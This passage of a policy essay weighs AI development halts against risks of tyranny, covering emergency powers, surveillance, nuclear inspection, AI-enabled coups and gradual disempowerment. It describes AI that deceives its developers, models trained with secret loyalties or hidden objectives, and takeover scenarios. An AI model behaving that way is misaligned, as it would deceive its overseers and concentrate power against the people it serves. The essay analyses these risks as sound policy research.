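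Another worry is that careful developers would stop while careless ones continued. MIRI estimated that Chinese companies would need about six months to catch up if American ones stopped alone. Critics of delay similarly argue that any extra step that slows only the most careful project leaves it less time for safety work before a competitor arrives. This is a strong objection to a company or country pausing alone for long, and it also counts against supporting a partial pause in the hope that others will join. It does not count against a halt that stops everyone, which is what MIRI wants for this same reason.

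Competitors also learn from the models the leading company releases, so they might take longer than six months to catch up if it stopped releasing them. Nobody knows how large this effect would be.

A pause could also harm safety research, because researchers study the models they have. If dangerous behaviour appears only in more capable models, a pause delays the chance to understand it. Yudkowsky replies in *AGI Ruin* that less capable models may not help much anyway. He guesses that about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will appear only after an AI starts deliberately behaving better to deceive its developers. Some may first appear when the AI could already kill its programmers and replace them.

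If he is right, building slightly better models for safety research helps less than it seems to, and each new model brings the danger closer. But his argument also makes a pause look less useful, because researchers would spend it studying models that do not have the worst problems. He might answer that they could look for better theories instead. Either way, researchers understand existing models so poorly that they would have enough to study during a pause of a few years.

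The company pauses of 2026 provide little evidence about these risks, but they do show that a leading developer can stop training without being legally required to, and start again under tighter controls, as OpenAI did in October. OpenAI needed a second pause so soon after its first, which suggests that the first did not fix everything.

These pauses were too short to test for a jump. At the same growth rates, effective computing power would grow by about 8 per cent in two weeks and about 40 per cent in two months, roughly the length of Anthropic's postponement. The pauses also covered only parts of the business, since OpenAI released two models in November. OpenAI's complaint about competitive disadvantage fits the worry about careless rivals, but the company has an interest in making that complaint, and the complaint does not show that any rival took more risks as a result. To learn whether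 a pause made takeover less likely, one would need to know what the same models would have done without it.

### Safety measures that let AI climb higher

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that if AI is as dangerous as safety researchers believe, ordinary safety measures may make things worse. They present this as a puzzle, an apparently sound argument for a conclusion most people will find very hard to accept.

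Their main example is a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet above the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. If she falls now, she will only break a few bones. With chalk she will climb higher before she falls, and that fall may kill her. So it would be wrong to give her the chalk, even though climbers use it for safety.

The argument about AI has the same form:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur. The authors have in mind something that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
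2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things can be expected to be.
3. Safety measures can be expected to make AI more powerful by the time it first fails.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not adopt the safety measures. The argument does not apply to every safety measure, however. Sterilising a scalpel, for instance, does not lead to more dangerous scalpels.

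Suppose that without some measure, an AI disaster would kill 10,000 people in 2028. With the measure, no disaster happens for another seven years, and during that time the measure looks like a complete success. Then, in 2035, a much more powerful AI kills 100 million people.

Even if the measure were not certain to fail, it would still increase expected deaths. With an even chance of the disaster in 2035, the expected number of deaths would be 50 million. The chance would have to be below 1 in 10,000 for the measure to reduce expected deaths. But this calculation assumes that the smaller disaster would have prevented the larger one.

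Cappelen and his co-authors discuss three replies. One, which they call optimism, is the hope that safety will improve faster than the danger grows, so that no failure need occur. They answer that every safety mechanism depends on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable it can be. Safety also takes precision that causing damage does not, just as a bullseye covering a tenth of a target can be more than ten times as hard to hit as the target itself. A more capable AI might help more with safety, but it would also be more capable of harm. Even if the two stayed roughly equal, the balance would fluctuate, and if the capacity for harm got ahead late in the process, even briefly, the result could be catastrophic. They compare this to Superman and Lex Luthor both growing stronger, so that the later Luthor gets ahead, the more he destroys.

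Mitigation means reducing the damage from a failure, like putting a net under the climber. The paper replies that damage is easier to do than to undo. Anyone can make a ripple in a pond by throwing a stone, but cancelling the ripple would take extremely fine control. Mitigation can also delay the first failure and so make it worse. But the paper concedes that some measures both prevent failures and limit the damage from them. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber go higher, where a fall would be worse, but she could also grab them as she fell, and might be better off overall. The resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend could also do both if the defences that prevented small attacks limited large ones too.

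Cappelen and colleagues use "holism" to mean looking beyond the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes his first attack larger, because he then starts with the town, but you should still save it. Similarly, if an AI catastrophe is coming whatever people do, they might as well prevent the smaller disasters before it. Cappelen and colleagues reply that nobody can be sure the catastrophe is coming. A superintelligence might ignore humanity, as people mostly ignore ants. A small disaster might also lead people to prevent the large one, while AI that seemed safe would attract more money and bring the large one sooner.

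This last answer shows that the argument depends on how people respond to a small disaster. A broken leg stops the climber, but a small AI disaster helps only if people then stop or become much more careful. If they carry on, 10,000 people die and the larger disaster still happens. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody, so it was far from a failure in the paper's sense, but it was a warning. In response, companies paused briefly and politicians proposed bills, but development continued. A disaster that killed thousands would surely provoke a stronger response, but that response might not be wise.

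The argument also counts much more strongly against some measures than others. Filters that make a model safe enough to sell are like the climber's chalk, because they help the developer keep going. So is a pause that ends when the developer has fixed the latest fault. An enforced halt is more like bringing the climber down, or at least making her stay at four feet. The paper suggests that its argument might support bans on some AI research or restrictions on hardware. Someone who accepted the argument could therefore favour more coercion and less of the voluntary safety work that almost nobody objects to.

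### Violence by individuals

None of these proposals calls for individuals to commit violence. In *Time* magazine in 2023, Yudkowsky proposed that governments enforce an international agreement and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He has rejected violence by individuals, partly because it would not stop AI. But a person who believes that a few companies are about to kill everyone may still decide that violence against them is justified.

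In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco offices to stay inside after a reported threat from a man previously associated with Stop AI, a protest group. Stop AI said that he had assaulted another member and renounced non-violence, and that it had alerted the police. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's San Francisco home, injuring nobody. Police arrested a 20-year-old man, and prosecutors alleged that he was carrying a document about the danger of human extinction from AI. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt by peaceful means, condemned the attack.

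Such attacks would be wrong even if the attacker's fears were justified, and they are also likely to make the danger worse. Killing or frightening one company's staff does not stop the other companies. Critch's warning about laboratories that fear for their physical safety also applies here. Frightened companies are likely to become more secretive, and their employees may be less willing to talk to outsiders who could hold the companies to account.

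## Whether emergency powers would be given back

Supporters of an enforced halt describe it as temporary, even if it lasts for decades. People who fear permanent tyranny doubt that governments would ever give back the powers used to enforce it. Governments have taken emergency powers hundreds of times, so there is some evidence about what they do afterwards, whereas an AI takeover has no precedent.

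### Emergencies and democratic decline

A state of emergency lets a government do things the law normally forbids, such as ruling by decree or banning gatherings. Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied sixty democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This is a relative increase, so if 2 in every 100 democracies would otherwise erode in a given year, 3.5 in every 100 would erode under a state of emergency.

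The two researchers described an earlier version of their work in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). Ratings by more than 3,000 country experts showed 54 cases of serious democratic erosion or collapse. The researchers compared these with two lists of declared emergencies and allowed for factors such as economic development and inequality. This version gave an increase of 59 per cent, so the estimate seems to depend a good deal on how the analysis is done.

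The association between emergencies and democratic decline may not be causal. Weak democracies may declare more emergencies, and a coup attempt can lead to both an emergency and a decline. Controlling for wealth and inequality doesn't remove this problem, because neither measures whether a president already wanted to rule for life. The study is good evidence that an emergency is a warning sign, but weaker evidence that the same powers would damage a healthy democracy.

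Turkey shows how a leader can keep emergency powers after the emergency formally ends. Following a failed coup in 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government jailed more than 40,000 people accused of plotting and fired more than 140,000 people. The emergency ended in 2018. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* reports that by then, while political activity was restricted, Turkey had adopted a new constitution that let Erdoğan keep governing by decree.

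The institute also examined Hungary, India, Venezuela and South Korea. It concluded that emergencies can speed up the erosion of democracy but don't make it inevitable. Since it picked five countries where democracy had declined, its comparison cannot show how often emergencies pass without harming democracy.

*Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorism harms democracy mostly by speeding up the growth of the state's security apparatus and by corroding politics. If measures to prevent AI takeover do the same, critics should worry more about the agency, inspectors and databases that remain after an emergency than about the declaration of the emergency itself.

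### Pandemic powers

The Covid-19 pandemic allows a somewhat fairer comparison, because strong and weak democracies faced the same threat in the same months. International IDEA's *Global democratic trends before and during COVID-19 pandemic* reports that more than half the world's countries declared a national emergency. As many as 93 did so in March 2020, but an average of only 51 emergencies were active after 1 July, according to its *Pandemic states of emergency* (2022). *Pandemic Backsliding* (Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2021) tracked breaches of democratic standards in 144 countries and found that most came early, though they remained frequent in the Middle East, North Africa, Asia and the Pacific.

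Most governments therefore gave back at least some of their powers. Many had little choice, because their orders expired. A review of nearly 60 democracies, quoted in Democracy Digest, found that over 90 per cent had set expiry dates for their emergency orders, usually 15 days to three months away. The exceptions were Costa Rica, Hungary, Poland, Slovenia and the United States. Costa Rica has long been one of Latin America's most stable democracies, so a missing expiry date does not by itself lead to tyranny.

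On 30 March 2020 Hungary's parliament let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree indefinitely, according to the V-Dem Institute's *Pandemic Backsliding*. In 2022 he declared a new emergency over the war in Ukraine and issued more than 170 decrees under it. Several had little or no plausible connection to the war, according to Topky's *Stav núdze sa v Maďarsku skončil, časť opatrení zakotvili do legislatívy*.

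Hungary's state of emergency ended on 14 May 2026, a month after Orbán lost an election (Erkul Dayanc, 2026, *Hungary ends state of emergency imposed during pandemic, Ukraine war*). Parliament wrote some of the decrees into permanent law, but these were measures such as fuel price caps and delayed loan repayments for farmers. Although the new government had criticised Orbán's emergency measures, in September it extended a separate migration emergency dating from 2016 until the end of the year. Human Rights Watch objects in *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026) that the conditions that could justify it do not exist.

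Good courts do not guarantee that a frightened government will obey the law. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali) identified 115 of 853 emergency declarations, or about 13 per cent, as unlawful, and found that autocracies were more likely to break their constitutions. During the pandemic, however, *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies, and that better rule of law was associated with a higher risk.

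Breaching democratic standards during the Covid pandemic did not seem to save lives. *Pandemic backsliding* (Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2021) found no relationship between such breaches and Covid death rates.

Some governments used the crisis to gain powers for later ones. Cambodia's one-party legislature authorised the government to ban gatherings and monitor digital communications in future emergencies, though Think Global Health noted that the government had not yet used these powers.

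The public would find it harder to judge when to end an AI halt than when to end pandemic restrictions, which supports the critics' case. People can see infections fall and demand their freedom back, but they could not see whether superintelligence had become safe to build. They would have to rely on experts, some of whom might work for the agency that enforced the halt.

### The ratchet and American surveillance

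In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that American government grew during wars and depressions and never fully shrank back afterward. Good Authority's *Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely* compares this to a mechanical ratchet, which turns only one way. Officials get used to their new authority, and the public comes to see it as normal. In 1943, for example, Congress made employers withhold income tax from wages to help pay for the war, and employers still withhold it today.

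But the US government also ended rationing after the Second World War and closed its censorship office within months of Japan's surrender. A government can also grow without becoming tyrannical. The federal government was much bigger in 1965 than in 1935, and Black Americans in the South had far more political freedom.

Voters noticed rationing every day, but they soon got used to tax withholding. Most people would never notice the monitoring of AI chips, so there might be little public pressure to end it.

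American surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001 is an example of the ratchet, and of how far reform can reverse it. That October, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept international calls and emails without a court order if it suspected a link to terrorism. The NSA also began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, including who called whom and for how long. Each authorisation lasted about 45 days, and Bush renewed the programme more than 40 times.

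The *New York Times* exposed the interception in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year. The government responded mainly by finding new legal authority for the surveillance. In 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side, approved the bulk collection of phone records. The law allowed the FBI to obtain records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation, and the court accepted that nearly everyone's calls were relevant.

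Most Americans learned of this only in June 2013, when the NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked one of the court's orders. Three months earlier James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, had told a Senate committee that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. A federal oversight board then found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended bulk collection a month later. The government did give up this power, but only after it had held it for almost 14 years and a leak had made the programme public.

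Section 702, another part of the system, has lasted longer. Congress first authorised it in 2008, and it lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. Officials defend it as a tool against drug trafficking and hacking as well as terrorism and espionage, according to CBS News' *Trump signs short-term FISA extension*. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) reports that it covers nearly 350,000 targets a year, some of whom are in touch with Americans. According to a court order cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Senate extends surveillance powers until April 30* (2026), FBI officials repeatedly broke their own standards when they searched intelligence related to the racial justice protests of 2020 and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021.

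These programmes show that officials can stretch a secret power well beyond its original justification and keep it after its value has become doubtful. The United States did not become a tyranny as a result, so the programmes aren't an example of surveillance leading to tyranny.

### Why nuclear inspection stayed narrow

The IAEA, the international nuclear inspectorate, has monitored civilian nuclear sites around the world for decades without gaining control over politics in the countries it visits. One reason is that its inspectors mainly account for nuclear material. They weigh it, seal containers and check cameras to find out whether anyone has diverted enough for a bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium.

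The standard agreement also limits routine inspections to agreed points and requires inspectors to avoid undue interference. A government may reject an individual inspector. The IAEA has no police, and its board can only refer a country to the UN Security Council if the agency finds a breach. These limits would leave an IAEA official with little power to harass an opposition party.

But even this system expanded after the Gulf War of 1991, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at sites it had never declared. The agency then drew up an additional agreement giving inspectors more information and access at shorter notice. Governments accepted these wider powers because the earlier inspections had failed. An AI halt would probably face more pressure to widen inspections, since its supporters think that even one failure could be fatal.

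Foreign inspections can also be used for spying. Newspapers reported in 1999 that American intelligence had used a separate UN inspection body in Iraq to eavesdrop on the country's military. The historian Garry Wills argues in *Bomb Power* (2010) that control of the bomb also had a broader effect, permanently increasing the power and secrecy of the American presidency.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) draws on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to explain that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and when the technology is not widely used across the economy. Otherwise inspectors need to see so much that they learn other secrets, and governments refuse to let them in. AI in general meets both conditions poorly. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet them better, because it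 would need the largest data centres and no economy yet depends on superintelligence.

They concede that this would change if training became much cheaper or could be spread over many sites. A rule covering a few enormous data centres might work much like nuclear inspection, but a rule covering 17 chips in a university basement would not.

### The danger of tyranny without controls

A halt should be compared with what would happen if AI development continued, though critics who point to the abuse of emergency powers often compare it with democracy as it is now. One danger of continued development is "*human* takeover" by whoever controls superintelligence, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats as separate from AI takeover.

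*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) explains how a small group might seize power without relying on people who could refuse an order. Human reluctance may have helped to save South Korean democracy in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk-Yeol declared martial law and ordered soldiers to take over the National Assembly. AI soldiers that obeyed only him would not have shown that reluctance. The Israel Democracy Institute attributes the attempt's overnight collapse to mass protest, the efforts of parliamentary staff and some hesitation in the security forces.

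Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways in which advanced AI could make a coup easier.

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems designed to obey him, perhaps one department at a time and with efficiency as the excuse.
- **Secret loyalty.** A company executive could train a model to serve him while it appeared to serve its users. If the model then helped to build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on. A government that bought these systems for its army would be arming someone else.
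- **Exclusive access.** A few people might have the only systems able to design new weapons, hack military networks or plan a coup. They would not need any hidden loyalty, because nobody else would have anything comparable.

They recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders audit them for hidden loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several groups. Some of this may be feasible. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a hidden objective into a model and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed without access to the model's weights or training data, which suggests that outside auditors would need a good deal of access. A real conspirator would probably also hide the objective more carefully.

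Katzke and Futerman add that an international race would itself concentrate power. Supporters of an American race to superintelligence usually assume that the winner will gain a decisive advantage over every other army. If so, the company, project leader or officials in control of the system would have the same advantage over the rest of the United States, and a coup against the democracy the race was meant to protect would be far more likely to succeed. A race would also have to be fast and secret, leaving little room for Congress or the public to decide who should control the system.

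This argument is strong against a race run on that assumption. It is weaker if AI advances gradually and several companies and countries stay close together, because then nobody gets a decisive advantage. The argument also shows only that a race is dangerous too, which doesn't make a halt safe.

Katzke and Futerman think two rational governments could agree to hold back without perfect verification. They describe a "trust dilemma", in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does too. In their illustration, each gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table swaps the 2 and the 0, which contradicts their explanation.) If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, a government can expect 10*p* points from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in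 nine.

If this is right, inspectors could tolerate more doubt and intrude less. But the result depends heavily on the scores. If racing alone were worth 9 points instead of 2, each government would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that the other would not race. A leader who expects superintelligence to make his country dominant might well score it that high.

A halt that exempted a secret military project would, by design, give the state exclusive access to advanced AI. MIRI claims that a halt carries less authoritarian risk than the present course, but this is much less plausible if the halt has such an exemption than if it binds everybody.

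### Safeguards and the failures they prevent

| Safeguard | Failure it prevents | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | A power continues because nobody repeals it | The person who holds the power can renew it |
| Divided authority | One leader uses the power alone | The others share his interests or fear him |
| Courts | Officials exceed the law or target an opponent | Judges hear only one side |
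| Public reporting | Abuse continues because outsiders don't know about it | Officials lie or leave things out |
| Narrow data collection | A later government uses old records for a new purpose | Officials change what the system collects |

It is hard to say how much each safeguard helps, because most of the evidence comes from individual cases. Van Lit points out that studies of institutional protections rarely compare countries where leaders dismantled democracy with similar countries where they did not.

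Those cases suggest that an expiry date works best when someone other than the holder of the power has to renew it. Bush could renew his own surveillance programme. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a US national emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it, and every president since Jimmy Carter has extended the one Carter declared over Iran in 1979.

Congress, by contrast, has to vote to keep Section 702. In April 2026 it passed two short extensions because its members could not agree on reforms. In June the House failed to pass another, which left the authority on course to lapse, as Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported. Yet deadlines have not produced the reform that many members want most, a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' data. Lawmakers from both parties have failed to enact one for almost two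 decades. A lapse may also change less than it appears to, because surveillance the court has already approved can continue until that approval runs out.

An expiry date is riskier for an AI halt than for a surveillance law. If a legislature failed to renew a halt in time, developers might restart training with all the chips they had accumulated, whereas a lapsed surveillance law would only deprive intelligence agencies of a tool. As a compromise, the most intrusive powers, such as interviewing researchers, could expire every year unless renewed, while limits on the largest data centres lasted longer.

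Under divided authority, inspectors might need approval from both a regulator and an independent judge before shutting down a data centre. But more vetoes are not always safer. Bjørnskov and colleagues studied 97 emergencies declared in response to domestic events and found that unlawful ones were more likely in countries with two legislative chambers than in those with one. A leader who expects a veto may bypass it. Two chambers also offer little protection if the same party controls both.

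Courts are more useful when someone argues against the government. The surveillance court might have read "relevant" more narrowly if a lawyer had argued for phone customers, and the 2015 reform allowed it to appoint outside lawyers in important cases. An AI developer could argue her own case against an order to stop, but the customers whose data inspectors might see would need someone to represent them.

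Public reporting would let outsiders spot abuse that no single court case would reveal. An agency could publish how many inspections it made, how many requests it refused and on what grounds. If it kept refusing companies that had criticised the government, journalists could notice. Some details would have to stay secret to prevent evasion, which would give officials an excuse to hide embarrassing ones too. Clapper's answer to the Senate shows why legislators also need access to the records themselves.

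Narrow data collection is probably the most dependable protection, because a future government cannot abuse information that nobody gathered. Congress used this approach in 2015, when it left phone records with the companies and made the NSA request specific ones. Inspectors could similarly record the size of a training run without learning the names of the data centre's customers. The protection lasts only as long as the equipment cannot easily collect more. If new software could redirect the monitoring to any purpose, courts would need to be stronger and public scrutiny closer.

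None of these measures would stop a leader who had an army of obedient AI systems. Governments would therefore need safeguards on their own use of AI as well as on their power to restrict how others use it.

### Evidence about whether a halt adds to the risk

Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that developers make superintelligence obedient to its owners and, if they do, a 10 per cent chance that someone uses it to seize lasting power. The risk of tyranny by this route is then 6 per cent. A halt that carried its own 3 per cent risk of tyranny would lower the overall risk if it removed all of that 6 per cent, but would leave it unchanged if it removed only half. Nobody has reliable figures for any of these probabilities, but some evidence could raise or lower the estimates.

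Milder controls could provide some evidence of whether governments would give back emergency powers. If officials used chip export rules or the European Commission's power to fine AI developers against political critics, or kept widening these powers for reasons unrelated to AI, that would count against giving them stronger ones. Researchers could also check whether democracy declines faster in countries that adopt strict controls on computing than in similar countries that do not. The comparison would take years, and few countries are important enough in AI to include.

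The case for a halt would be stronger if armies began replacing soldiers with AI systems that answered to one leader, or if a company or government had far better models than anyone else and kept them to itself. It would also be stronger if auditors regularly failed to find loyalties that researchers had planted in test models. Reliable audits and close competition among several independent developers would weaken the case.

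The design of a proposed halt is also evidence of whether emergency powers would be given back, and critics can examine it before anyone has those powers. A halt that exempts the government's own laboratories, or lets the enforcing agency decide when its work is finished, is more likely to increase the risk of tyranny than one that binds the government too and expires unless a legislature renews it.

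## Restricting how people use AI

An enforced halt would mainly restrict the people who build AI. Everyone else could keep handing decisions to existing systems, which is how gradual disempowerment would happen. Measures against it have to apply to the banks, ministries, workers and customers who use AI, including many who use it sensibly.

### How sensible choices could add up

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make their argument in six steps:

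1. Economies, states and cultures now give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems in line partly on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting. They also have influence simply because the systems need them. In the United States, payment for labour makes up about 60 per cent of GDP, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent.
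3. If AI does the work, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike has little force when the employer doesn't need the strikers. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to voters, much like one that lives on oil revenue.
4. Where a system already rewards harm, AI may pursue the reward more effectively. Media companies already profit from addictive content, for example, and AI could make it more addictive.
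5. The losses spread, because companies that grow rich through AI can use their money to influence laws and public opinion.
6. If all these systems drift away from human interests together, people may lose the ability to command resources or influence events. Eventually they might struggle to get food and energy.

This can happen even if everyone acts sensibly. Suppose 100 business owners each decide whether to let AI run their firm. An owner who does so gains 3 points, but she also slightly weakens people's control over the economy, and each of the 100 owners, herself included, loses 0.05 points as a result. She is 2.95 points better off for switching, whatever the others do. But if all 100 switch, each gains 3 points and loses 5, so they all end up 2 points worse off than if nobody had.

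Real competition would push owners harder, because one who refused to use AI might lose customers to those who used it. Expecting AI can also speed up its adoption. If students think AI will do accounting in five years, fewer will train as accountants, and firms will then have more reason to use AI.

The economic part of this argument is open to doubt. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, points out that people would still own companies and shares after they stopped earning wages, and that governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. The more likely result is then that a few people hold nearly all the power. According to the notes, if AI is otherwise well aligned, the disempowerment of everybody is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed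 aristocracy, which was very wealthy at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Someone who owns no shares loses her influence whichever side is right.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the feedback in such scenarios only makes things worse. He expects people to notice what is happening and organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues consider such resistance but think the companies' growing wealth could overcome it. If Jedlička is right, the resistance would probably produce laws limiting the use of AI, so his objection is not a reason to think such laws are unnecessary.

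### From measurement to prohibition

The proposed remedies differ in whom they restrict and why. Some are paternalistic and restrict a person for her own good. Others address a collective-action problem, restricting everybody because their separate choices add up to a harm that none of them can prevent alone. Paternalism is usually harder to justify, since adults may take risks with their own lives that they may not impose on others.

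The mildest remedy is to measure how much influence people still have. Statisticians could track AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and estimate how many major corporate decisions AI makes. Companies would lose some secrecy but could use AI as before. The measurement is meant to warn the public, so it isn't paternalistic, though it could still become intrusive. Kulveit and colleagues also want to track how common and how deep people's relationships with AI systems are. An anonymous survey could do that without officials reading anyone's conversations.

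A progressive tax on AI revenue leaves firms free to automate but takes away some of the gain, and their customers may pay part of the tax through higher prices. It is meant to protect other people, since the money would go to those who had lost their wages or towards subsidies for human work. Once every employee uses AI, however, it will be hard to tell how much of a firm's revenue comes from it.

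The tax could also shift the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens have some leverage over a government they fund, but they depend on its goodwill if they live on its payments. Parliament could reduce that dependence by fixing the payments in law so that no official could withhold them from a critic, but a later parliament could change the law.

A rule requiring a human decision-maker would prevent hospitals from letting AI make the final diagnosis and patients from choosing a cheaper, fully automated clinic. If the aim is to protect a patient who would rather trust the AI, the rule is paternalistic. But it might also protect everyone by keeping enough doctors in practice to notice when the AI is wrong.

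Kulveit and colleagues also suggest restricting AI's ownership of assets and its autonomy in particular fields. A strict version might forbid a founder from leaving her company to an AI, or stop voters from appointing an AI judge even if they trusted it more than a human one. The concern is again mainly about the combined effect of many such choices, since one AI-owned company would hardly matter but an economy full of them might not need people.

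A ban on ownership by AI might achieve little by itself. As *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* observes, a person can let AI make money for her without ever checking on it, so the AI can control wealth it doesn't own. The ban would also rule out the property rights that Salib and Goldstein want to give AI systems so that they have something to lose by fighting. Someone who mainly fears AI takeover may therefore oppose the ban, even if someone who fears gradual disempowerment supports it.

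### A bank that may not let AI decide

Suppose a law bars banks from letting AI make the final decision on a loan. One bank receives 100,000 applications a year, and a loan officer needs 20 minutes to read each one properly. Reading them all takes about 33,000 hours, the work of about 21 people, and costs $1.5 million at $45 an hour, while an AI system might do the same work for very little.

Employing the officers would mean higher interest or longer waits for borrowers, and the bank might stop offering loans too small to cover the cost of an officer's time. Some borrowers would also get worse decisions. If the AI predicts defaults better than the officer, she will turn down people who would have repaid and lend to others who then lose their homes. She may also be prejudiced, although an AI trained on past decisions may have learned the same prejudice.

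In return, an applicant whose income fell while she was nursing her father could explain this to someone who could make an exception. The bank would keep staff who understood lending and might notice if the system began to favour customers who were profitable because they kept paying late fees. Thousands of people across the country would still have some say over who gets credit, and some of them might refuse if a government told banks to cut off its critics.

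The cheapest way around the law is for the officer to approve whatever the system recommends. At one minute per file, one person could do the work for $75,000, so the bank would save over $1.4 million by obeying only the letter of the law. It would not have to tell her to hurry, because she would soon learn that her managers blamed her only for bad loans she had made against the system's advice. The bank could also let AI reject weak applications as "incomplete" before any final decision was due. Customers could avoid the law too, by borrowing through a foreign app.

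Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of evasion, and expect more of it when a rule sacrifices more value. A regulator could make the officer record her own view before seeing the system's output, limit how many files she handled in a day, and publish how often officers overruled the AI. Each would make evasion harder, but would also put more of the bank's ordinary work under official supervision.

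The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, is milder. It gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions made solely by automated means. A company can still automate these decisions with a person's explicit consent if it lets them ask for human review. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that even a credit score could count as such a decision if the lender relied heavily on it. This approach suits applicants who want to protect themselves, but it does much less to prevent gradual disempowerment, because nearly everyone might consent to get a cheaper loan.

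### Wider and more lasting than a halt

Some people who take gradual disempowerment seriously think preventing it by restricting how people use AI would take far more intervention than stopping AI development. MIRI's proposed halt would apply to AI researchers and the owners of fairly large chip clusters, while the lending rule would apply to every bank in the country, and hospitals, courts, newspapers and armies would need their own rules.

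These rules would also have no natural end. Supporters of a halt can say that it should end once researchers have solved alignment. But in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, the AI systems already do what they are told, and they would keep outcompeting people for as long as they were better or cheaper.

International agreement would be harder too. If governments cannot agree to restrain a few AI companies, they are unlikely to agree on how every firm may use AI. A country that restricted AI use on its own might fall behind, and the strongest economies would then be in the countries where people had the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI's influence to serve "mostly as stopgaps". In the United States, right-to-compute laws like Montana's could make even temporary limits harder to pass.

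This is a good argument for acting before AI becomes much more capable, but it does not show that a halt would be less coercive overall. A lending rule resembles ordinary banking law. One country can try it, a court can strike it down, and enforcing it does not require threatening missile strikes on data centres. A halt also would not stop banks from replacing most of their loan officers with today's models, if those models are already good enough.

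Defenders of the rules can also argue that some restrictions don't reduce people's choices. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1973 about ice hockey players who went without helmets. A player who wore one gave up a small advantage, so most didn't, although many would have welcomed a rule that made everybody wear one. A bank manager who wants to keep her loan officers may be in a similar position. Competition may force her to replace them with AI or close the bank, and a law restricting such replacements would let her keep them.

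This reply is convincing only if most of the people a rule binds would vote for it, knowing what they would give up. The lending law would also bind managers who would gladly automate and borrowers who care only about speed. And a national parliament cannot bind foreign lenders the way a hockey league can bind all its teams.

### The intervention ladder

Health officials have long faced similar questions about smoking, diet and infectious disease. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public health*, a British report from 2007, proposed an "intervention ladder" to help answer them. Measures higher on the ladder restrict choice more and need stronger justification. Officials have used the ladder, and Hampshire County Council's *Archived decisions* include it as an appendix. The AI examples below are illustrations and do not come from the report.

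| Rung | Health example | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate choice | Compulsory isolation of infectious patients | No AI judges |
| Restrict choice | Removing unhealthy ingredients from food | A person must decide on loans |
| Disincentives | Taxes on cigarettes | A tax on AI revenue |
| Incentives | Tax breaks for cycling to work | Subsidies for human work |
| Change the default | Salad as the standard side dish | Lending software waits for a person unless the bank changes the setting |
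| Enable choice | Free help to stop smoking | Applicants may ask for a person |
| Provide information | Campaigns about exercise | Labels on AI-made content |
| Do nothing, or monitor | Tracking disease rates | Measuring AI's share of the economy |

A government that followed the ladder would need to explain why labels and subsidies would not be enough before it banned anything. It might not have to try them all first. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics notes that information campaigns did little to get people to wear seatbelts, and that seatbelt use became nearly universal only after the law required it.

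The Nuffield Council on Bioethics also says that some measures need each person's consent, while a fair democratic process may be enough for others. A risky medical treatment normally needs individual consent, but a measure that only limits some choices may not. Officials would still have to publish their evidence, give reasons that the people affected could recognise as relevant, and let them challenge the decision. A lending rule could meet these conditions without every bank agreeing to it.

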